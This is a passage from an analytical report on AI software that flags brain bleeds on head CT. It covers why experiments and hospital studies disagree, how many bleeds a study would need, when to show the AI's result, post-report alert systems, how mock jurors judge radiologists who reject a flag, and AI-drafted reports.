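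The students and residents in Fussell's experiment did much worse, and both groups were considerably less accurate when the simulated AI gave them a wrong answer. The Korean radiologists had ten years' experience and could check the patient's history and other examinations, so they had more grounds for overruling a program.

### Why experiments and hospitals give different answers

Test sets contain a far higher proportion of bleeds than most hospital worklists, so when the software flags a scan that the reader thought was clear, the flag is more likely to be correct in a test than in a hospital. If the average reader and the software in Yun's experiment made independent errors, 67% of these flags would be correct in the test, but only 10% would be correct in a hospital where 5% of scans have a bleed. A reader who accepted every such flag would find more bleeds in both places, but in the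 hospital she would report nine false bleeds for every real one she added.

Readers in experiments also have more room to improve. The general radiologists in Yun's experiment missed 7.3% of the bleeds on their own. The two general radiologists in the Korean hospital missed almost none, probably because they knew why each patient needed a scan and because ordinary bleeds are often easier to see than those in a test. In Alabama, neuroradiologists and emergency radiologists missed about 1.4%, which Savage and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the lack of improvement. They also suspect that the software didn't speed up reports because its pop-up window was separate from the worklist.

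An experiment could also underestimate how much the software helps a tired radiologist. Novak and colleagues suggest that their radiologists may have made fewer mistakes for the software to catch because distraction and fatigue had been removed.

Another weakness of the hospital studies is that they compare different patients at different times. In Alabama, bleeds were somewhat more common in the second period, by more than chance would readily explain. If the extra bleeds were large and obvious, sensitivity would have risen without any help from the software, whereas faint ones might have hidden a real benefit.

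### How many bleeds would a study need?

The hospital studies were also much too small to detect the kind of improvement that is still possible when radiologists miss very few bleeds. A standard formula gives the approximate number of bleeds needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

bleeds needed in each group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

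Here p₁ is the share of bleeds that radiologists miss without the software, and p₂ is the share they miss with it. If the software halved the 1.4% miss rate seen in Alabama, p₁ would be 0.014 and p₂ would be 0.007, and the formula gives a required sample of about 3,300 bleeds in each group. Savage and colleagues had 735 bleeds in one group and 1,368 in the other. They also used a stricter significance level of 1% because they tested five measures. Even if the software had prevented half of all misses, their study would have had about a one-in-six chance of a significant result.

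| Miss rate without and with the software | Bleeds in each group | Scans in each group if 21% have a bleed | Scans in each group if 5% have a bleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.9% and 5.45% (Berlin's rate, halved) | 390 | 1,900 | 7,800 |
| 5.6% and 2.8% (Yun's readers) | 800 | 3,800 | 16,000 |
| 1.4% and 0.7% (Alabama's rate, halved) | 3,300 | 16,000 | 66,000 |
| 1.4% and 1.1% (Alabama, as observed) | 21,500 | 102,000 | 430,000 |

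About 21% of the Alabama scans had a bleed, so a study there would need some 32,000 scans to detect a halving, three times as many as the actual study had. Confirming the tiny improvement that Savage and colleagues observed would take more than 200,000 scans.

An experiment avoids much of this problem because several people read each scan. In each condition, Yun's nine readers produced 1,314 readings of scans with a bleed from a set of only 296 scans, almost as many as the 1,368 in the second Alabama period. They also missed bleeds four times as often as the Alabama radiologists, so there were many more misses to compare. The same people read the same scans in both conditions, which reduces chance variation further, and the formula doesn't account for that reduction.

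A hospital like those in the Berlin network would be a better place to look for a gain in practice. The Berlin researchers collected nearly 5,000 scans in five months, so collecting the 7,800 needed for each group would take about eight months. Most of the work would be having experts reread the scans in which neither the radiologist nor the software had found a bleed.

Random assignment would deal with the differences between periods. The University of Glasgow's *ACCEPT* trial randomizes the use of qER across four British sites, but its stated aim is to test whether the software shortens the time to a report. If someone checks the reports for missed bleeds, the trial could also show whether radiologists find more of them with the software.

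## When should the software's finding be shown, and who answers for a rejected flag?

A hospital can show the software's result before the radiologist reads the scan, after she records her own answer, or only if her signed report disagrees with it. The timing affects which errors the software can catch and which it can cause. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, a radiologist working alone misses 25 of 500 bleeds. The software flags 18 of those 25, but it also flags 285 scans that she correctly reads as clear, and it misses 43 of the bleeds she finds.

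| When the result appears | What it could catch | What it could cause |
|---|---|---|
| Before she reads the scan | The 18 bleeds, while also getting flagged scans read sooner | She overlooks some of the 43 unflagged bleeds, or reports false ones |
| After she records an answer | The 18 bleeds, a little later | She withdraws some of the 43 correct findings, or adds false ones |
| After she signs a report that disagrees | The 18 bleeds, perhaps after the patient has gone home | A reviewer adds false bleeds to reports |

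None of the three can catch the other 7 bleeds, which the software misses too.

### A flag before the reading

A flag can move a patient up the queue only if it comes before the reading, when it can also change how the radiologist searches. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers who saw boxes around suspected lesions found the lesions sooner and looked at them for longer, although the whole reading took longer. A box on a head CT could lead a radiologist to a bleed she would have overlooked. But she can also come to depend on the boxes, and the mammography experiments suggest that readers then miss more of what the program leaves unmarked.

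Radiologists may also respond differently to flags as they get used to them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* followed a hospital system as it introduced software that detects pulmonary embolism. Radiologists rejected 30% of the flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned which flags to trust or deferred to the software more often. Agreement rates can't distinguish the two, because accepting more flags raises agreement whether or not the flags are correct.

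### A result after the first answer

In the second arrangement, the radiologist reads the scan without help and records whether she sees a bleed. The software's answer then appears, and she can keep or change her own. This keeps a missing flag from influencing her first search, provided she doesn't search less carefully because she knows she will see the software's answer.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared this arrangement with showing the AI's advice at the start. Nineteen veterinary radiologists assessed 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven of them saw the advice together with the image, and they reported 71% of the findings that the AI had flagged. The other eight saw it only after giving provisional answers, and they reported 65%.

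The second group revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that disagreed with the AI. The AI was probably right in most of those disagreements. Its accuracy was 94%, theirs was 90%, and their final answers matched its answers 89% of the time. For yes-or-no answers, these figures imply that the AI was right in about two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. If the radiologist in the example changed her mind as rarely when the AI disagreed with her, she would accept about one of the 18 correct flags.

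She might do better than that, because she would have only one spot to recheck for a flag on a head CT, whereas the veterinary radiologists had 33 answers to reconsider for each image. The order also mattered less for findings that, like a bleed, need immediate care. The two groups reported 67% and 65% of those that were flagged.

Answering first seemed to give some protection against bad advice. On the findings with the most reliable reference standard, radiologists who answered first were right 66% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its answers immediately. When the AI was right, they did slightly worse (94% compared with 96%). With so few participants, these differences could be due to chance.

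In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists similarly seemed reluctant to accept advice that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the advice was correct. Automation bias occurred in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, but it made participants rely more heavily on the AI, including when the AI was wrong.

In an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, breast radiologists were much easier to sway than the veterinary radiologists had been. Six of them read 200 mammograms, and the researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 readings (36.1%) when they saw it before answering and in 61 of 180 (33.9%) when they saw it afterward, so committing to an answer first gave them almost no protection. Moving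 to a neighboring category may feel like a smaller concession than reversing a yes or no, which could explain the difference between the two groups. Heatmaps roughly halved both rates, but the session with heatmaps always came last.

The newest evidence on timing comes from a dermatology study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. People without medical training judged whether images of moles showed cancer, and primary care doctors listed possible diagnoses for images of skin disease. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that users deferred more to the AI when its explanation came before they made their own diagnosis. The people who deferred most were the least accurate without help. Clinicians mostly resisted wrong advice, so the effect of timing may be smaller for them. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI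 Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) notes that the findings favor making users commit to a hypothesis first.

That recommendation may not carry over to head CT. Someone judging a photograph of a mole already knows where to look, so early advice can affect only the judgment. A radiologist has to find the blood first, and the dermatology study couldn't show whether early advice makes people search less.

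Waiting for the radiologist's first answer before showing the software's could also slow reading, though Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that it did. Their two groups spent an average of 189 and 191 seconds per image, but individual speeds varied so much that they could have missed a real difference of a minute. A hospital could still let the software reorder the worklist while hiding its answer, but the radiologist would probably guess why a routine scan had moved to the top.

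### An alert after the report is signed

The third arrangement alerts the radiologist only when her report and the software disagree. *AI-based software for lung nodule detection in chest X-rays* (2022) argues that this spares her most of the useless suggestions. In the example, only 303 of the software's 735 flags would need attention. A computer can also use her report to discard flags on known findings, such as the expected postoperative blood that the Melbourne software flagged.

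*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a health system that used both an early flag and a late alert. From March 2020 to September 2022, its radiologists read 111,674 urgent CTs while Aidoc's software checked the scans for bleeding in the head, neck fractures and pulmonary embolism. After a radiologist signed a report, a language program determined whether the text described the condition. The system automatically emailed a quality team if the report was negative, the software had given a high probability of a positive finding, and nobody had opened the software's result.

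The software had flagged 12,412 scans, and 46 of them met all three criteria. A second review confirmed a missed diagnosis on 26 of the 46 (57%). In 85% of the confirmed cases, the hospital corrected the report and documented that it had communicated the finding within 24 hours of the original signature. The team received about one alert every three weeks, so the alerts added very little work. The abstract does not divide the 26 among the three diagnoses, so some or most of them may not have been bleeds.

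The language program has to interpret the words around "hemorrhage". "No hemorrhage" is negative, "stable subdural hemorrhage" is positive, and "hemorrhage cannot be excluded" could reasonably be classified as either. As with the Rochester method, the system would never send an alert about a negative report that the program misclassified as positive.

The third condition leaves out rejected flags. The researchers wanted to catch inadvertent disagreements, and a radiologist who has opened a flag and still reports no bleed has presumably disagreed on purpose. Without this filter, the workload could be much heavier. If the radiologist in the example opened all 303 flags and accepted 12 correct and 14 false ones, as before, her reports would still contradict 277 flags, 6 of them correct. Someone would have to review about 46 scans to find each additional bleed. With the filter, nobody reviews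 these scans, and the 6 bleeds stay out of the reports.

The 26 missed diagnoses are therefore only part of what the radiologists missed. If one in 20 of the 12,412 flags was false, there were about 620 false flags, yet only 20 reached the quality team. Radiologists must have opened most of the rest, or the software must have given them too low a probability. Some correct flags could have failed to reach the team for the same reasons.

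Opening a flag is also an imperfect sign that a radiologist considered it. In the pulmonary embolism study, the software displayed a bright orange alert, and the researchers recorded how often radiologists moved the pointer over it. The least engaged group did so for 8% of alerts, the middle group for 26% and the most engaged group for 45%. The middle group agreed with 91% of the flags, and the other two with 81%. A radiologist can notice an alert and dismiss it without opening it, or open it while a colleague is asking her a question and never look at it properly. Cross-Check's filter would send the unopened flag for review and leave out the opened one.

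Other radiology services have tried similar reviews. A practice that reads six million examinations a year reports in Radiology Business that its software finds an average of 40 missed pulmonary embolisms a month, which go to its quality committee. Topff, Beets-Tan and Hartkamp (2024) had an outside radiologist review disagreements on chest X-rays and found very few clinically relevant misses.

### Reviews for each extra finding

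Cross-Check needed fewer than two reviews for each missed diagnosis. The figure was about four in Berlin, where Kundisch and colleagues audited scans read without the software, and it would have been about 25 in Moscow.

| | Flags on negative reports | Correct flags | Reviews per finding | Findings per 1,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Check | 46 | 26 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Berlin | 117 | 29 | 4.0 | 5.9 |
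| Moscow | 305 | 12 | 25.4 | 3.5 |

Berlin and Moscow differ most in how often the software raised false flags. The Berlin software wrongly flagged about 2% of the scans without a bleed, and the Moscow programs about 13%. At the Berlin rate, the Moscow programs would have raised about 43 false flags instead of 293, and the Moscow figure would have been 4.6 reviews per bleed.

Whether radiologists could see the flags also affects which disagreements were counted. In Berlin, nobody had seen the flags, so the disagreements included every bleed that the radiologists missed and the software found. In Moscow, radiologists could see the flags, so each correct flag they accepted removed a useful disagreement from the count, while each false flag they rejected stayed in it. Cross-Check kept only flags that nobody had opened, which makes its cases more like Berlin's, but it also required a high probability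 and covered three conditions.

The Moscow figure is also hypothetical, because nobody there ran an alert system.

A system that needs fewer reviews per finding doesn't necessarily catch more. Cross-Check needed the fewest reviews per finding but also had by far the fewest findings per 1,000 scans. A hospital could lower the ratio further by reviewing only the flags with the highest probability, but it would then miss more of the faint bleeds that radiologists tend to overlook.

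### How mock jurors judge a missed bleed

A radiologist who rejects a correct flag may have to defend that decision in court. In a 2025 experiment published in *NEJM AI*, Bernstein, who led the chest X-ray experiment with false "Normal" labels, tested how jurors might judge such a radiologist. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that more than 1,300 members of the public considered lawsuits against a radiologist, including one over a missed brain bleed. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had detected the abnormality, and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong.

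The radiologist missed the bleed in every version of the case. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was involved, half did when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters did when the AI had found it. A correct flag made the radiologist look considerably worse. She got little protection when the AI also missed the bleed, and the difference between 56% and 50% may be due to chance.

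Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist. In the group where the AI had also missed the bleed, some participants learned its false omission rate, the share of its negative results that are wrong (about 0.5% in the example). Only a third of them sided with the patient.

When a radiologist has rejected a flag, the useful figure is the percentage of false flags among those that contradict the radiologist's reading (94% in the example), not among all flags (39%). She can cite the first figure only if her hospital has measured it.

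### Reading twice

The team's next experiment tested whether timing affects liability. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a 50-year-old whose brain CT the AI had correctly flagged. The radiologist reported no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other, she read it first without the AI and then again with it.

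Of the participants who read the first version, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) who read the second. (Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to do so, but these figures give 41%.) The radiologist in the second version both formed an opinion before the flag appeared and looked twice, so the experiment can't show which of these influenced participants. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein calls the second reading a trade-off because it takes longer but should reduce liability.

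A second look could protect the radiologist in court, because her record will show two careful readings, but it may do little for the patient. If she behaves like the veterinary radiologists, she will almost never change her answer, even when the software's flag is correct.

Both experiments probably make jurors' decisions look more clear-cut than they would be in court. Participants read a short description in which the AI was known to be right and the patient was harmed. Real jurors hear opposing experts argue about whether the blood was visible, and most malpractice cases settle before trial.

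Courts work differently in Germany, where judges usually rely on a court-appointed medical expert. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked 248 German physicians, 1,202 American laypeople and 1,358 German laypeople to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected AI advice on a chemotherapy dose. When the advice matched standard care, all three groups considered accepting it more reasonable than rejecting it. The German physicians rated accepting it 6.03 out of 7 on average and rejecting it 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting the advice got similar ratings.

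Medical training doesn't seem to remove the penalty for rejecting AI advice. But a radiologist who rejects a flag has less to cite in their defense than a doctor who rejects an unusual dose, because a treatment guideline can define a standard dose but can't settle whether a particular gray smudge is blood.

### The incentive to accept flags

A radiologist faces no consequences for rejecting a false flag, but if she rejects a correct one, she may face a lawsuit that she is more likely to lose than if her hospital had never bought the software. Baird, who worked on both mock-juror experiments, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." The legally safest response for the radiologist is to report a possible bleed and recommend another scan.

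Patients bear most of the harm from that response. If the radiologist in the example accepted every flag, the 285 patients with false flags could have an unnecessary scan or go without a drug they needed. Few would learn that the flag was wrong, so they would be unlikely to sue.

Keeping the AI's findings on record could strengthen this incentive. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions store them permanently with the images, where a lawyer could later find a rejected flag. The same article cites a survey by the European Society of Radiology in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility when AI contributes to harm, and another 41% favored sharing it with the manufacturer. In the experiment on reading twice, the radiologist was the only defendant, so participants couldn't assign any blame to the company or the hospital.

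A hospital could weaken the incentive by measuring how often flags are false and letting radiologists record why they rejected one. A note such as "Thick dura, unchanged since March" would help a colleague reviewing the scan, and would help the radiologist if she had to explain her decision two years later. These experiments did not test whether such a note would influence jurors.

### When the software writes the report

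Some newer programs draft the whole report, so when they detect no blood, the draft may contain a sentence such as "No intracranial hemorrhage." The radiologist no longer has to interpret the absence of a flag, but if the sentence is wrong, she has to notice and delete it. A wrong sentence resembles the false "Normal" labels in Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, except that she can accept it just by signing the report.

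*New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes results Aidoc released for its own drafting program, First Read. Specialists reviewed more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had started as drafts. They found discrepancies likely to matter clinically in 2.4% of CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the rates were 3.3% and 4.8%.

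If these preliminary figures hold up, drafts help radiologists more than they mislead them. But the CT total combines many kinds of error. With the drafts, radiologists could catch more fractures and tumors but miss more of the bleeds that the drafts omit. The difference would also be misleading if radiologists used First Read mainly for easier scans. First Read is still investigational. Imaging Technology News (2026) notes that the FDA has not cleared it and that its "breakthrough" designation, which the agency gives to promising devices, covers four findings on chest X-rays.

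Researchers at Northwestern Medicine built their own program for drafting reports. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* reports that it saved an estimated 5.7 minutes per CT report, with no difference in how often radiologists later added corrections. Corrections are a poor measure of missed bleeds because radiologists can correct a miss only after someone notices it. ScienceBlog reports that peer reviewers checked 800 X-ray studies and found no difference in accuracy between reports with and without AI. If 1% of reports contained a serious miss, 800 would contain only about eight, too few to compare.

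Radiologists may also become more accepting of AI-drafted reports with practice. In *Radiologist Interaction with Artificial Intelligence-Generated Preliminary Reports*, five radiologists read 756 chest X-rays in seven batches. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they found acceptable rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. They may have become better at checking drafts, or less thorough. Researchers could investigate which is true for head CT by counting how often radiologists added a bleed that the draft had omitted.

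Having the software draft the report also undermines the alert after signing. Cross-Check works by comparing separate answers from the radiologist and the software. If the software writes "No intracranial hemorrhage" and the radiologist signs it, the two answers match and no alert goes out. A hospital could use another company's program for the check, since one product can catch bleeds that another misses, as happened in Stockholm.
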